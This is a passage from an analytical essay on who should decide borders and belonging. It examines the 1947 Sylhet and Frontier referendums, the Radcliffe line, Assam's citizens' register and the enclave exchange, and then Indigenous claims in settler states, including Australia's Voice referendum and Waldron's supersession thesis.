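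Britain held referendums in only two places, using the same restricted rolls. One was the North-West Frontier Province, which was overwhelmingly Muslim but had a government allied with Congress. The governing party wanted the ballot to include independence for the Pashtuns. When Britain offered only India or Pakistan, the party told its supporters not to vote. Pakistan won by 289,244 votes to 2,874. The roll had 572,798 names in a province of about three million people, so a little over half of the registered voters, and less than a tenth of the inhabitants, voted for Pakistan. The neighbouring tribal areas had no vote. Pakistan might well have won under any franchise, but the 99% result is weak evidence of how many Pashtuns would have preferred independence.

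### Sylhet, counted in different ways

The other referendum was in Sylhet, a Muslim-majority district of Assam, which was a mainly Hindu province. Sylhet had once belonged to Bengal, and its voters had to choose between rejoining the eastern part of Bengal, in Pakistan, and staying with Assam, in India. The government fixed the polling dates on 3 July, according to Bangladesh on Record's *Sylhet Referendum*, and voting began on 6 July. The totals in Dasgupta, in *Sylhet Referendum*, are 239,619 for Pakistan and 184,041 for India. The district had five subdivisions:

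| Subdivision | Registered voters | For Pakistan | For India | Share for Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Sylhet | 141,131 | 68,381 | 38,871 | 63.8% |
| Habiganj | 135,526 | 54,543 | 36,952 | 59.6% |
| Sunamganj | 90,891 | 43,715 | 34,211 | 56.1% |
| Karimganj | 100,243 | 41,262 | 40,536 | 50.4% |
| South Sylhet | 79,024 | 31,718 | 33,471 | 48.7% |
| Whole district | 546,815 | 239,619 | 184,041 | 56.6% |

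If the district had been treated as a whole, all of Sylhet would have gone to Pakistan by 55,578 votes. If each subdivision had decided for itself, South Sylhet would have stayed in India by 1,753 votes and Karimganj would have joined Pakistan by 726. Instead, the boundary commission gave South Sylhet to Pakistan and left a large part of Karimganj in India.

A vote of all Assam might have produced the same result as the district's vote, but for a different reason. Assam's leaders wanted to be rid of Sylhet because the province would be more homogeneous without it. According to the Dhaka Tribune, its premier, Gopinath Bordoloi, had said in 1946 that he wished to hand the district over to East Bengal. So the province could have voted Sylhet out of India even if most people in Sylhet had wanted to stay.

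The effect of the limited franchise is harder to estimate. The roll covered fewer than one in five of the district's inhabitants and left out nearly all the tea estate workers, most of them non-Muslim migrants from other parts of India. The estates had a labouring population of 197,272. Only 11,449 of these workers had qualified to vote in 1946, in a special labour constituency, and the referendum excluded even them. Adding those 11,449 could not have changed the result, because the margin was almost five times as large. If half of the estate population were adults, all of them could vote, and they had turned out at the same rate as the rest of the electorate, they would have added about 76,000 votes. India would have needed about 86% of those votes to win.

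That is possible, but it would mean giving every adult on the estates the vote while keeping the restrictions for everyone else. Under universal suffrage, the district's poor Muslim peasants would have voted too. Muslims were about 60% of the population, more than Pakistan's share of the vote, so a full franchise could just as easily have widened Pakistan's lead. Religion did not determine every vote, though. The Jamiat, an organisation of Muslim clerics, campaigned alongside Congress and the Communists to keep Sylhet in India, according to The Wire's *Sylhet Referendum Is a Reminder*. Britain's choice of unit probably mattered more than its choice of franchise, at least for South Sylhet.

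### Five weeks to draw the line

Sir Cyril Radcliffe, the London barrister who chaired the boundary commissions for both Bengal and Punjab, arrived in India on 8 July. He had never been there, and the parties thought this would make him impartial. He learned only after arriving that he had to finish by 15 August. He protested, but Jinnah, Nehru and the viceroy, Lord Mountbatten, all insisted on the date.

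The other four members of each commission were judges, two chosen by Congress and two by the League. They split along party lines, so Radcliffe made the difficult decisions alone. He had no geographers, no adviser who knew how to draw a boundary, and no time for a survey. Some of the judges' advice was also unhelpful. According to Live History India's *Five Weeks' Notice*, one of the League's nominees asked Radcliffe to put the hill town of Darjeeling in Pakistan because the judge's family spent their summers there.

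The commission for Punjab had instructions to find the "contiguous majority areas of Muslims and non-Muslims" and to take "other factors" into account. Bengal's instructions were much the same. Finding the majority areas required population figures, but Congress argued that the 1941 census was unreliable and that the other factors should therefore matter more. The League defended the census and wanted to ignore almost everything else. The instructions counted the Sikhs, who were not a majority in any district of Punjab, only as non-Muslims, although many of their shrines and much of their farmland lay in the west.

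No one had defined the other factors. Radcliffe usually followed existing district and village boundaries, and he gave a lot of weight to canals, railways and ports. In Punjab he wrote that railways and water systems should in some places override the religious majority. He gave Pakistan the Chittagong Hill Tracts, where only 3% of the people were Muslim, apparently because the area depended economically on the district around the port of Chittagong. He gave India the Muslim-majority district of Murshidabad, as the Indian writer Kaushik complains.

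A draft of 8 August put part of the Ferozepore district of Punjab, with its important canal headworks, in Pakistan. The final award gave it to India, and many Pakistanis concluded that Mountbatten had made Radcliffe change the line. Radcliffe's own private secretary supported the accusation in 1992, but Radcliffe destroyed his papers, so we may never know whether it is true. Chester thinks Mountbatten may well have influenced the award, but that the dispute wrongly assumes partition was otherwise an objective procedure. She says the judges made a chaotic process look just, and that its main purpose was to let Britain leave quickly. Her description seems right, and would be even if the line had not changed after the draft.

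Radcliffe delivered his awards on 12 August by Chester's account, or on the evening of the 13th according to *Transfer of Power* (2022). Mountbatten held them back until 17 August. He said publicly that he did not want to spoil the independence celebrations, but the minutes of his staff meeting show that he chiefly wanted to keep Britain from appearing responsible for the disorder that would follow. For the first two days of independence, people near the line did not know which country they were citizens of, and in some places they raised both flags.

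### Counting the displaced and the dead

Estimates of the death toll vary widely because nobody kept a reliable count at the time. Chester gives between 500,000 and one million. VoxDev's *Drawing the line*, a summary of economic research, gives 180,000 to one million for the period from March 1947 to January 1948. Chester also reports that attackers raped or abducted tens of thousands of women and girls.

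The migration figures have a better basis. *The Big March*, by Bharadwaj, Khwaja and Mian, compiles district figures from the censuses. It puts the number of arrivals at 14.5 million, using the 1951 censuses of India and Pakistan, which counted people who had come from the other side of the border. The Dhaka Tribune breaks this down into 7.3 million Hindus and Sikhs who moved to India, 6.5 million Muslims who moved to what is now Pakistan, and 0.7 million Muslims who moved to what is now Bangladesh.

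No census counted the people who had left a district, so the economists inferred their number by comparing the minorities in the 1931 census with those still there in 1951, after allowing for expected growth in between. They estimated that 17.9 million people had left, 3.4 million more than had arrived anywhere.

Those 3.4 million "missing" people are the difference between a projection and a count, not a death toll. They include people who were murdered or who died of disease and hunger on the way, but could also include people who changed their declared religion, left the subcontinent, or were missed by the census. A small error in the growth rate assumed over twenty years would also change the total substantially. The number is probably only a reason to suspect that the lowest estimates of deaths are too low. Chester's older figure of ten to twelve million migrants also looks too low beside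 the 14.5 million arrivals.

The published version of *The big march* found that migration was much heavier across the western border than the eastern one. By 1951 hardly any Muslims remained in most of Indian Punjab, and hardly any Hindus or Sikhs in Pakistani Punjab. Radcliffe's line fits the population of Punjab far better now than when he drew it, because so many people fled or were killed. Someone who applied Miller's test only to the people who live there today might mistake it for a natural boundary.

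Chester argues that rumours about where the line would fall contributed to the killing, and that the violence might have been lower if local officials had had more time to prepare. In August many of those officials were refugees themselves. Sir Evan Jenkins, the governor of Punjab, had warned of mass violence and pleaded for advance notice of the award, saying that even a few hours would help. The army set up a special force for the border areas on 1 August, but by 12 August Jenkins was reporting that it was too weak, according to *Constitutional Relations Between Britain and India*, the published collection of British documents.

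But haste cannot explain all of the violence. Punjab had already seen massacres in March, before there was a plan for partition, and Mountbatten's defenders say that a longer wait would have meant civil war. Chester herself doubts that a different line would have been much better, because Muslims, Hindus and Sikhs lived too close together for any line to separate them. A slower partition would still have left millions of people on the side they feared, but it might have given them time to sell their farms and travel under guard, or given governments time to persuade them that they could safely stay.

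The narrow franchise did a different kind of harm, because the poor suffered more from partition than the well-off did, and most of them had no part in choosing it. It is hard to show that universal suffrage would have prevented any killing, since a mass electorate can vote for partition too, but it would have given the poor a say in the risk they bore. Partition therefore supports the warning that a new border can do a new wrong, possibly a greater one than the old border did. It is weaker evidence against redrawing borders in general, because this border was drawn in five weeks and published after independence, and hardly anyone who wants to redraw a border proposes to do it that way.

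### The Assam register

The border separated people more slowly in the east. Hindus and Muslims went on crossing it for decades, some along routes that had been internal before 1947. In Assam, many people came to fear that migrants from the other side would outnumber them and control elections. A six-year protest movement ended in 1985 with the Assam Accord, which set the cut-off date at 24 March 1971, the day before the Pakistani army began the crackdown that led to the independence of Bangladesh. People who had come to Assam before 1966 became citizens. Those who came between 1966 and the cut-off could too, but the state would keep them off the electoral roll for ten years.

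To enforce the date, the government updated a register of citizens first drawn up in 1951. Applicants had to find themselves or an ancestor in the 1951 register or on an electoral roll from before the cut-off, and document the family connection. About 33 million people applied, submitting some 66 million documents. The final list, published in August 2019, left out 1,906,657 applicants, according to Hindustan Times' *Yet to begin issuing rejection slips to 1.9 million*.

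This uses history to define the demos in an unusually literal way, since a person's citizenship can depend on whether a clerk wrote down a grandfather's name in 1951. The rule is hard on people whose families were poor, illiterate or often on the move, whichever side of the border they came from. Some cut-off date may have been unavoidable, and 1971 was more generous than the 1951 date that many in the movement wanted. Even with a reasonable date, though, such a rule can demand proof that many genuine citizens do not have.

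Seven years later the register still has no legal effect, and exclusion from it does not make anyone a foreigner. The Indian Express' *Seven years on, how Assam's NRC process remains incomplete* explains that an excluded person has the right to go before a foreigners tribunal, which decides citizenship cases, but first needs a rejection slip stating the reasons. In September 2026 the central government told the Supreme Court that officials had not begun to issue these slips, because the state had not handed over the data and the register was still not officially in force. The 31.1 million people on the register have not received their identity cards either.

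Few people in Assam are satisfied with the list. The state branch of the Jamiat, whose clerics had campaigned to keep Sylhet in India, is among those asking the court to make the government finish the process. The All Assam Students' Union, which helped lead the old protest movement, thinks the list let too many people in. In November 2026 the Supreme Court asked the central and Assam governments to respond to the union's request for a re-examination, according to India Today NE's *Supreme Court issues notices to Centre, Assam Government on AASU plea* (2026). The state's governing party, the BJP, will not accept the list unless officials verify it again. It says the list includes illegal migrants and wrongly excludes nearly 1.2 million indigenous people, as India Today NE's *Assam BJP rejects existing NRC without reverification* reports. If that figure is roughly right, most of the exclusions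 were mistakes.

The tribunals still declare people foreigners case by case. In July 2026 the Supreme Court protected some of them and held that the state's wish to prevent false claims cannot override judicial fairness, according to Deccan Chronicle's *SC Protects Individuals Declared as Foreigners by Assam Tribunal* (2026). But most of the pressure is to expel people. *HC flags over 1.16 lakh foreigners awaiting deportation in Assam* (Senjo, 2026) reports that the state's High Court complained of a "very grim picture" because 116,946 declared foreigners were still in Assam at the end of June, neither caught nor expelled. Assam's chief minister says the state repatriated 1,679 people in the two years to the end of June, according to Sentinel Assam's *Assam Expels 38 Illegal Immigrants in Early Morning Operation* (2026). By the state's figures, it expelled another 28 from Sribhumi district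 on 7 November. Sribhumi is the new name of Karimganj, the part of Sylhet that voted for Pakistan by 726 votes and stayed largely in India.

### The enclaves

India and Bangladesh have since redrawn part of their border with far less harm. At partition, scattered pieces of the princely state of Cooch Behar lay inside British Bengal, and pieces of Bengal lay inside Cooch Behar. This had been a local oddity for centuries, but it became a serious problem when Cooch Behar joined India and the land around many of its outlying pieces went to Pakistan. By the time India and Bangladesh exchanged these enclaves, there were 162 of them, 111 Indian ones in Bangladesh and 51 Bangladeshi ones in India. Residents could not legally reach their own country without crossing a foreign one, and most had no police, state school or vote.

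At midnight on 31 July 2015, India and Bangladesh each absorbed the other's enclaves inside its territory. India gave up about 17,000 acres and received about 7,000. A joint headcount in 2011 had found just over 51,000 residents, and each could choose either nationality. Nearly all stayed where they were and took the nationality of the country around them. Fewer than a thousand people in the former Indian enclaves chose to remain Indian and move to India, where some spent years in temporary camps. Nobody in the Bangladeshi enclaves chose to move to Bangladesh.

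So redrawing a border can work when the governments agree on the line first and the residents can choose without having to leave home. The exchange of enclaves was also much easier than dividing Punjab in 1947, because neither country lost anything it valued much and no community feared its neighbours as so many people in Punjab had. Even so, India's parliament did not approve the necessary constitutional amendment until 2015, 41 years after the two governments had agreed on an exchange, and the people in the enclaves suffered from the delay.

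## Indigenous nations inside settler majorities

In Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, settlers came in such numbers that the original inhabitants became minorities in their own countries. Those settlers' descendants and later immigrants now make up most of the electorate that decides on Indigenous claims. Even when these elections are fair, Indigenous voters cannot win one unless many other people vote with them.

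| Country | Indigenous population | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Australia (2021 estimate) | 983,700 | 3.8% |
| Canada (2021 census) | 1,807,250 | 5.0% |
| New Zealand (2023 census) | 887,493 | 17.8% |
| United States (2020 census) | 9.7 million | 2.9% |

The American figure includes everyone who ticked the Native American box along with another one. Those who ticked it alone are 1.1% of the population.

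### How nations became minorities

Diseases such as smallpox, measles and influenza caused many of the Indigenous deaths, often reaching communities before the settlers did. War, massacre and hunger killed many of the survivors. Nobody knows how many people lived in what is now the United States before Europeans came, but it was certainly millions. The 1900 census counted about 237,000 Native Americans. Immigration also helped make Indigenous peoples minorities. When Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Britain in 1840, there were perhaps forty Māori in New Zealand for every European. Less than twenty years later, Europeans were the majority.

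Treaties could have limited the losses, but governments broke them when they wanted land. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, describes how Britain bought most of New Zealand's South Island from the Ngāi Tahu tribe. It paid just over £14,750 for 34 million acres and left the tribe with 35,000 acres. The Waitangi Tribunal, which New Zealand set up in 1975 to examine such grievances, found that Britain had acted unconscionably and had repeatedly breached the Treaty of Waitangi.

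In the United States, the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux and required the signatures of three-quarters of adult Sioux men before they could give up any more land. After prospectors found gold there, American negotiators got signatures from about a tenth of the men, and in 1877 Congress took the hills anyway.

Two doctrines made such takings look lawful. Under the doctrine of discovery, the first European power to reach a territory gained a claim to it that the other powers had to respect. The US Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in 1823, holding that Native nations could keep living on their land but could sell it only to the government. The other doctrine is *terra nullius*, Latin for "land belonging to no one". Historians dispute officials' early use of the phrase, but Britain treated Australia as land without owners, and the colonial authorities made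 no recognised treaties there.

Australia's High Court rejected this reasoning in the *Mabo* case in 1992. It held that Aboriginal rights to land could have survived colonisation, but also that no Australian court could question how the Crown had acquired sovereignty. Aboriginal people can therefore claim land rights in court, but cannot challenge the Crown's right to govern the land.

### Citizenship without consent

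In 1924 Congress passed the Indian Citizenship Act, which made citizens of all Native Americans born in the United States who were not citizens already, about 125,000 out of roughly 300,000. Many Native Americans had campaigned for citizenship, and many had fought in the First World War. The act did not affect their rights to tribal property. But Congress did not ask anyone to apply or agree, and the act did not secure the vote, since Arizona and New Mexico kept most reservation residents from voting until 1948.

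The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, a confederacy of six nations on both sides of the Canadian border, objected to the Indian Citizenship Act of 1924. They had treaties with the United States and thought that one party to a treaty could not make the other party's people its citizens by passing a law. The Onondaga, one of the six nations, wrote to President Coolidge to refuse citizenship. The Tuscarora chief Clinton Rickard later wrote that "our citizenship was in our own nations". When an Onondaga man challenged his conscription on these grounds in 1941, a federal appeals court ruled that Congress could make him a citizen regardless of the treaties. Many Haudenosaunee still refuse to vote in American elections, and some travel on Haudenosaunee passports.

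The all-subjected principle, which holds that people bound by a state's laws should have a vote in it, supports the 1924 act. But the Haudenosaunee objected to being subject to those laws at all, and the principle does not resolve that objection. Still, Congress already claimed almost unlimited power over the tribes, so in practice the alternative to citizenship was to be ruled without a vote. The fear that citizenship would dissolve the nations has proved only partly right, because tribal governments still exist and their members belong to both their tribes and the United States. Congress could have met most of the objection by offering citizenship to those who wanted it.

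### Australia votes on the Voice

On 14 October 2023 Australians voted on whether to recognise the country's First Peoples in the constitution by establishing a body called the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Voice. An Indigenous convention at Uluru had asked for such a body in 2017. The Voice would have advised parliament and the government on matters relating to Indigenous people, but it would have had no veto, and parliament would have controlled its membership and powers. Supporters expected it to improve Indigenous health and employment, according to the BBC's *A wrap of today's Voice referendum vote* (2023).

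The Australian Electoral Commission (AEC) ran the vote under a double-majority rule, which requires a majority of voters nationally and a majority in at least four of the six states to change the constitution (AEC, *2023 Referendum*, 2023). The final count was 6,286,894 for Yes (39.94%) and 9,452,792 for No (60.06%) (AEC, 2023). All six states voted No. The Australian Capital Territory, which contains Canberra, voted Yes, but the territories count only towards the national total. The proposal would have failed under a simple majority too.

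It is harder to say how Indigenous people voted, because the ballot was secret and nobody counted their votes separately. Polls in early 2023 put their support at about 80%, but the samples were small, and most other Australians also supported the Voice at that time. The results from remote Aboriginal communities are better evidence. Yes won about 92% at Wadeye and 84% on the Tiwi Islands, both in the Northern Territory. WfaAR's *First Referendum for 24 Years is Lost*, by a republican campaign group, claims that every majority-Indigenous community in the territory voted Yes. But it also gives the territory's turnout as only 71.5%, and most Indigenous Australians live in cities and towns, where their votes can't be separated from everyone else's.

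The Northern Territory as a whole voted 60% No, according to the National Indigenous Radio Service's *Final Voice referendum results released*. This figure is weak evidence of Indigenous opinion, since about 70% of the territory's people are not Indigenous. Prominent Aboriginal opponents included Senator Jacinta Nampijinpa Price, who argued that the Voice would divide Australians by race, and Senator Lidia Thorpe, who thought it too weak and wanted a treaty first. Most Indigenous voters probably supported the Voice, but the size of that majority is unknown.

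Indigenous votes could not have changed the result of the 2023 referendum. No won by 3,165,898 votes, more than three times the entire Indigenous population, including children. Settler majorities are not inherently hostile. In 1967, a constitutional referendum under the same rule produced a 91% vote to count Aboriginal people in the official population and let the national parliament make laws for them. But in both years, the outcome depended on what non-Indigenous voters wanted.

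### The case for one electorate

Many No supporters made the serious democratic argument that a constitution binds every citizen, so every citizen should have an equal say in changing it, whatever their ancestors did or suffered. Weighting votes by descent would bring back the kind of distinction that Aboriginal Australians had to fight to abolish. It would also require someone to decide who counts as Indigenous, and would give an immigrant who arrived last year less say because of a wrong done in 1850.

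This is a good reason for everyone to vote on a constitutional amendment. It is a weaker reason for rejecting the Voice. The Voice would have given nobody an extra vote, though a permanent advisory body for one group does give its members a channel to parliament that other citizens lack. The argument also assumes a single people whose members should be equal. If some of those members belong to nations that never agreed to join, one can treat them as equal citizens for most purposes and still think their nations should decide some things for themselves.

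Miller's distinction between a decision's constituency and its scope helps here. A First Nation that runs its own schools or controls its own land is much like a city council that decides local matters, and a permanent minority especially needs matters on which the majority cannot outvote it. But many Indigenous claims also affect other people. A river may run through other people's farms, and a sacred site may contain a mine that employs thousands.

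### Waldron's supersession thesis

The argument for a single electorate relies on the assumption that the settlers' descendants are rightfully there. Jeremy Waldron has given the most influential defence of that assumption. He is a New Zealander whose ancestors settled in the South Island, and he admits that this background affects his views. He grants that settlers took much of the land unjustly. Suppose that in 1860 settlers hold land to which an Indigenous people is entitled, and call this unjust situation S1. Call today's situation, with the settlers' descendants still on the land, S2. His argument runs roughly as follows.

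1. What people are entitled to depends partly on circumstances, such as how much of a resource there is and how many people need it.
2. Circumstances can change greatly between S1 and S2.
3. So the principles of justice that condemned the settlers' possession in S1 may permit it, or even require it, in S2.
4. If they do, the possession is no longer unjust, although the original taking was.

His example is a plain where each group has its own waterhole and there is enough water for all. Out of greed, group F forces its way into group G's waterhole and uses it without letting G use F's. Then a drought dries up every waterhole except G's. Even if F had stayed at home, G would now have to share with it, because people may not keep others from the only water within reach. So F is now entitled to a share of the water that it had been taking unjustly.

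This claim is about the injustice itself, not the remedy. F may still owe G compensation for the raid, but F's present use of the water is no longer unjust. Only someone who thinks property rights never depend on circumstances could deny that this can happen, and few people think that.

In a further version, F's members could have walked to another waterhole if they had stayed at home, but their own aggression has left them too far away. Waldron concedes that the raiders may deserve less for that reason, but their infant children do not, and many of the children would die on the journey. An injustice can therefore create some of the facts that later make its results just.

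New Zealand has many times more people than it had in 1840, most of them live in cities, and Britain would not take in all those of European descent. Waldron therefore finds it impossible to believe that justice there requires what it required in 1840. He accepts that apologies and at least symbolic compensation may be due, but he rejects reversion, the idea that land and authority should simply go back to their previous holders, who would then set the terms on which everyone else stays.

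### Possible is not actual

Waldron claims to have shown only that supersession is possible, and repeatedly says that nothing guarantees it. Patton, in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession*, emphasises this limit and doubts that the colonisation of Australia meets the conditions. In his original 1992 article, Waldron also said that the thesis applies only if people are honestly trying to arrange things justly for the future. A government that tolerates great inequality in everything else can hardly cite fair distribution as its reason for refusing to return land.

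The waterhole example also works because the alternative is death from thirst, whereas returning empty government land would not put anyone's life at risk. Ownership is also a bundle of separate rights to use land, control it, visit it and profit from it, so need may override one right and leave the others intact. A family living on stolen land may be entitled to stay in its house, while the original owners are entitled to ground rent if the family can afford it. A company that owns a forest for profit has a weaker claim than the family, since its shareholders have not built their lives around it. If the farmers leave a valley, the right to use it could return to the nation that lost it. Waldron's own premises, applied to each right separately, therefore seem to support a great deal of restitution. In *Supersession*, his 2022 reply to critics, Waldron accepts that an injustice can be superseded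 to different degrees.

Most importantly for the choice of a demos, F gains a share of the water but not obviously the right to outvote G about how to use it, even if F has more members. Waldron argues that people who unavoidably live side by side should treat each other as a new community. That might well give everyone present a vote on some matters. But a new community can have treaties, a federal structure or reserved powers, so the thesis does not by itself support a single electorate for everything.

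### Wrongs that continue

Sanderson (2011), in *Against Supersession*, attacks three arguments he sees in Waldron's work: that nobody can know what would have happened without the injustice, that entitlements fade, and that changed circumstances can make an unjust situation just. Sanderson, a member of the Opaskwayak Cree Nation, answers the first by arguing that the injured party is the nation, and that its attachment to its land was so far from commercial that it would very probably never have sold. He answers the second by arguing that land can remain central to a people's life after it has been divided and resold. Waldron had conceded in 1992 that religious and cultural attachments can survive for a century or more. Sanderson's main complaint is that Waldron treats an ongoing wrong as past.

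Murdock (2022) makes a similar argument about sovereignty. She holds that settler colonialism is continuous, and that Waldron's thesis helps confine both its injustices and Indigenous nations themselves to a past that nobody can recover.

The fact that the dispossession continues does not refute the supersession thesis, because the dispute is about whether it is still unjust. But the critics can show that governments still break treaties or govern Indigenous people badly, which are present wrongs by anyone's standard. Waldron agreed in his reply to Murdock that if the existing state cannot function properly for Indigenous people, that is relevant to whether supersession has happened. So the critics may be right about most actual cases, even though their general objection fails.

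In *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals*, Christie, an Indigenous legal scholar in Canada, refuses to argue on Waldron's terms. Waldron's argument needs theories of how people come to own land and of which changes matter morally, and Christie points out that both come from European philosophy. Many Indigenous peoples understand their relation to land as a web of responsibilities, which a theory of property does not capture. Christie also sees no sign that governments are rushing to return land whose loss is no longer unjust, the danger Waldron warns against. In 1997 Canada's Supreme Court recognised Aboriginal title, a right to exclusive use and occupation of land, as a substantial property right. But by 2019 Indigenous people held only one piece of land under this title, and governments could still infringe the title if they could justify doing so to a Canadian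 court.

In his reply, Waldron granted that his account was thin and that Indigenous understandings of land should complement it. This is a significant concession, because if a people's bond with a place does not depend on using it every day, losing the use of it for a century may not weaken their claim much. Christie's argument still leaves a problem, because people with different ideas of justice live in the same valley and need common terms for deciding who may build a dam there.

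American judges have reasoned in a way similar to Waldron's. The Oneida, another Haudenosaunee nation, bought back parts of their old reservation in New York and claimed that the land was again exempt from local taxes. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled against them, citing the doctrine of discovery, the long delay, and the fact that almost everyone living there was now non-Indian. But for most of the delay, the Oneida had no court where they could bring the claim.

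### Settle and wait

If enough time and enough children born to settlers can make a conquest just, a conqueror has a reason to send settlers and keep the territory. Waldron takes this worry seriously and gives two replies. First, the passage of time alone doesn't make a conquest just, and circumstances might never change in the settlers' favour. Second, an unjust settlement is unjust now, so governments ought to stop it, or reverse it if it has already happened. The possibility that later circumstances will supersede the injustice doesn't excuse waiting. If anything, it makes acting more urgent, because the victims suffer further from knowing that their claim may expire.

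Waldron argues that we should not pretend the thesis is false, even to discourage future conquerors, because that would deny people what justice now requires for them in order to deter somebody else. He compares this to hanging an innocent man as a warning. His objection seems right about the children at the waterhole, but it is less convincing about governments, which can announce rules in advance. A state that refuses from the start to protect settlers' titles wrongs nobody, and fewer families will then build their lives on stolen land. Waldron comes close to saying this when he observes that people form their expectations around what the law protects.

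### Israeli settlements and Palestinian return

In a 2004 paper, Waldron applies the thesis to two disputes in which the injustice was recent or still in progress. One is over the settlements Israel has built in the territories it occupied in 1967. The other is over the claim to return to what is now Israel, made by Palestinians who fled or were driven out in 1948 and later, and by their descendants. He assumes for the sake of argument that the expulsions were wrong, and says he finds the injustice of the settlements undeniable.

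He thinks the conditions for supersession are mostly missing in the settlements. New Zealanders of European descent have nowhere to go, but every settler lives within a day's walk of a state that would take them in. Many settlers hope to extend Israel's borders rather than seek fair terms with their neighbours. But he accepts that supersession could happen one day. He even says that successful ethnic cleansing might change what justice requires if the people driven out had no real prospect of returning, which he calls a distressing feature of the thesis.

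Defenders of the settlements reject his starting point. They argue that Jews have an ancient connection to the land, that Arab forces destroyed Jewish communities there in 1948, and that the territory had no generally recognised sovereign before 1967. The International Court of Justice advised in 2024 that the settlements are unlawful. More than half a million settlers now live in the West Bank outside East Jerusalem, about twice as many as when Waldron wrote, and many were born there. They could still move to Israel, but they now have more to lose.

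Waldron is much firmer about Israel itself. He holds that either Jewish settlement there was not unjust to begin with or events have long since superseded the injustice, and that driving Israelis out would be catastrophically unjust. But it does not follow that Palestinians have lost their right to return, because both peoples might be able to live there.

The main argument against return is that it would threaten Israel's character as a Jewish state. Waldron is sceptical of claims to national self-determination in general, and notes that most modern states expect their citizens to live alongside people of other nations. But he thinks that if any people has a right to do what it must to keep a secure homeland, the Jews do, given the Holocaust and the long history of murderous antisemitism. He also asks whether the refugees' attachment to the land has weakened over the decades. He thinks Palestinian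 leaders deliberately kept it alive, but he does not think this makes it count for less. He leaves the question of return open.

The thesis most clearly protects people who have nowhere else to go, which describes most Israelis but also many Palestinian refugees, who have no citizenship anywhere. The thesis less clearly protects a majority's wish to remain the majority. An Israeli can reply that for Jews, having a place to live has not been separable from being the majority, because they have often survived only where they controlled the state. Waldron was considering the return of perhaps a million people. The United Nations now has nearly six million registered Palestinian refugees, including descendants, so a full return could change who holds political power.

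### People who would not exist

Claims to repair face a different difficulty even where circumstances have not changed. Compensation normally aims to make people as well off as they would have been without the wrong. But colonisation changed who met whom, and when, for everyone in these countries. Without it, a Māori woman alive today would almost certainly never have existed. As long as her life is worth living, colonisation therefore seems not to have made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

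Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, argues that the problem defeats any theory that makes redress depend on an injury. Defining injury as falling below a minimum standard of living avoids the comparison with a life that never happened, but it implies that stealing a rich man's bicycle injures nobody and that a land theft does not injure the victims' descendants if they are now comfortable. Lambrecht instead bases the claim on the wrong itself. A stranger who breaks into your house and sleeps in your bed while you are away wrongs you even if you never find out and lose nothing.

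This also helps answer the supersession argument. Harrison, in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, points out that changed circumstances may defeat a claim for the land's return without defeating a claim to payment or apology for the taking. Lambrecht thinks that Harrison's version fails for people born after the taking, because it relies on injury, but that the distinction survives if claims rest on wrongs.

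Someone still has to explain how a theft in 1860 wronged a person born in 1990. One answer is that the wrong continued after 1860, because every later government that could have returned the land or paid for it, and did neither, wronged people who already existed. Another is that the victim was a nation, which existed before the theft and still does. *Legacies of Historical Injustice*, the introduction to a collection of papers, reports the philosopher David Heyd's argument that appealing to groups does not avoid the problem. Waldron adds that a tribe may keep its name while becoming a very different body. For treaties, though, the second answer seems good enough. Canada's constitution still protects treaty rights agreed before any living Canadian was born, and it would be odd to say that those rights lapsed because different people would have existed without the treaties.

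By the same argument, if colonisation made no living Māori worse off, it made no living descendant of settlers better off either. Those descendants still hold the land and need some justification for holding it.

### Treaties, courts, land and seats

New Zealand has gone furthest with negotiated settlements. In 1998 it apologised to Ngāi Tahu and gave the tribe assets worth NZ$170 million, a small fraction of what the tribe had lost, in return for giving up further historical claims. In 2024 a small party in the governing coalition introduced a bill to redefine the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi, subject to approval in a referendum of all voters. The referendum would have let one party to the treaty outvote the other on what it meant. After mass protests, parliament rejected the bill in April 2025 by 112 votes to 11.

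In November 2025 the Australian state of Victoria signed the country's first treaty with Aboriginal people. It creates a permanent elected Aboriginal body, due to begin work in 2026, that can advise the state government and question ministers. Unlike the national Voice, the body needed only an act of the state parliament. A later parliament can repeal that act, and the opposition promised to do so if it won the state election due in November 2026.

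Courts can protect a minority that would be outvoted. In 1980 the US Supreme Court awarded the Sioux about $105 million for the Black Hills, including interest. The Sioux have refused the money, which has since grown to well over a billion dollars, because they want the land.

Aboriginal title in Canada now covers much more land than when Christie wrote. In September 2025 a British Columbia court declared, with the agreement of the provincial and federal governments, that the Haida hold title to all of Haida Gwaii, islands off the Pacific coast. The governments' agreements with the Haida leave private property there unchanged. A month earlier, in a contested case, the same court had recognised the Cowichan Tribes' title to roughly 800 acres of Richmond, near Vancouver, some of it privately owned. The Cowichan had not asked the judge to cancel the private owners' titles, but many owners were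 alarmed, and the governments appealed. In December 2025 New Brunswick's Court of Appeal held instead that courts cannot declare Aboriginal title over private land.

The Richmond owners had bought in good faith from people whose title the state guaranteed. Loewe (2024), in *Compensation and Overcoming of Historical Injustice*, argues that governments correcting old wrongs cannot disregard such legitimate expectations, and thinks these expectations strengthen the case for supersession. They are certainly a reason not to evict anybody. But the Crown sold land it had no right to sell, so the Crown, not the Cowichan, should pay to protect the buyers.

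Land return is easiest where nobody lives on the land. In June 2025 the Yurok Tribe in northern California finished recovering about 47,000 acres of forest along the lower Klamath River, which more than doubled its holdings. A conservation group had bought the land from a timber company in stages. The return did not require any homeowners to move or voters to approve it.

Reserved seats are meant to remedy Indigenous peoples' lack of representation in the legislature. An 1835 treaty entitles the Cherokee Nation to a delegate in the US House of Representatives, but the House has never seated one. New Zealand has had Māori seats in parliament since 1867. There are now seven, and Māori voters choose whether to register for these or for the general seats. The seats guarantee Māori a presence in parliament, but parliament can abolish the seats by a simple majority. Many local councils had also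 created Māori wards. Under a 2024 law, 42 councils had to put theirs to a vote of all local electors in October 2025, and voters in more than half of those council areas chose to abolish them. The law did not require such a vote for any other kind of ward.

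## The Baltic states and the citizenry from before annexation

Estonia and Latvia came very close to reversion, the return of authority to its former holders that Waldron rejects. The Soviet Union annexed both in 1940. When they regained independence in 1991, they gave automatic citizenship only to people who had been citizens in 1940 and their descendants. This excluded more than a million people who had arrived under Soviet rule, or whose parents had, from the citizenry of the country they lived in. Lithuania, which had been annexed in the same way, offered citizenship to nearly all its residents.

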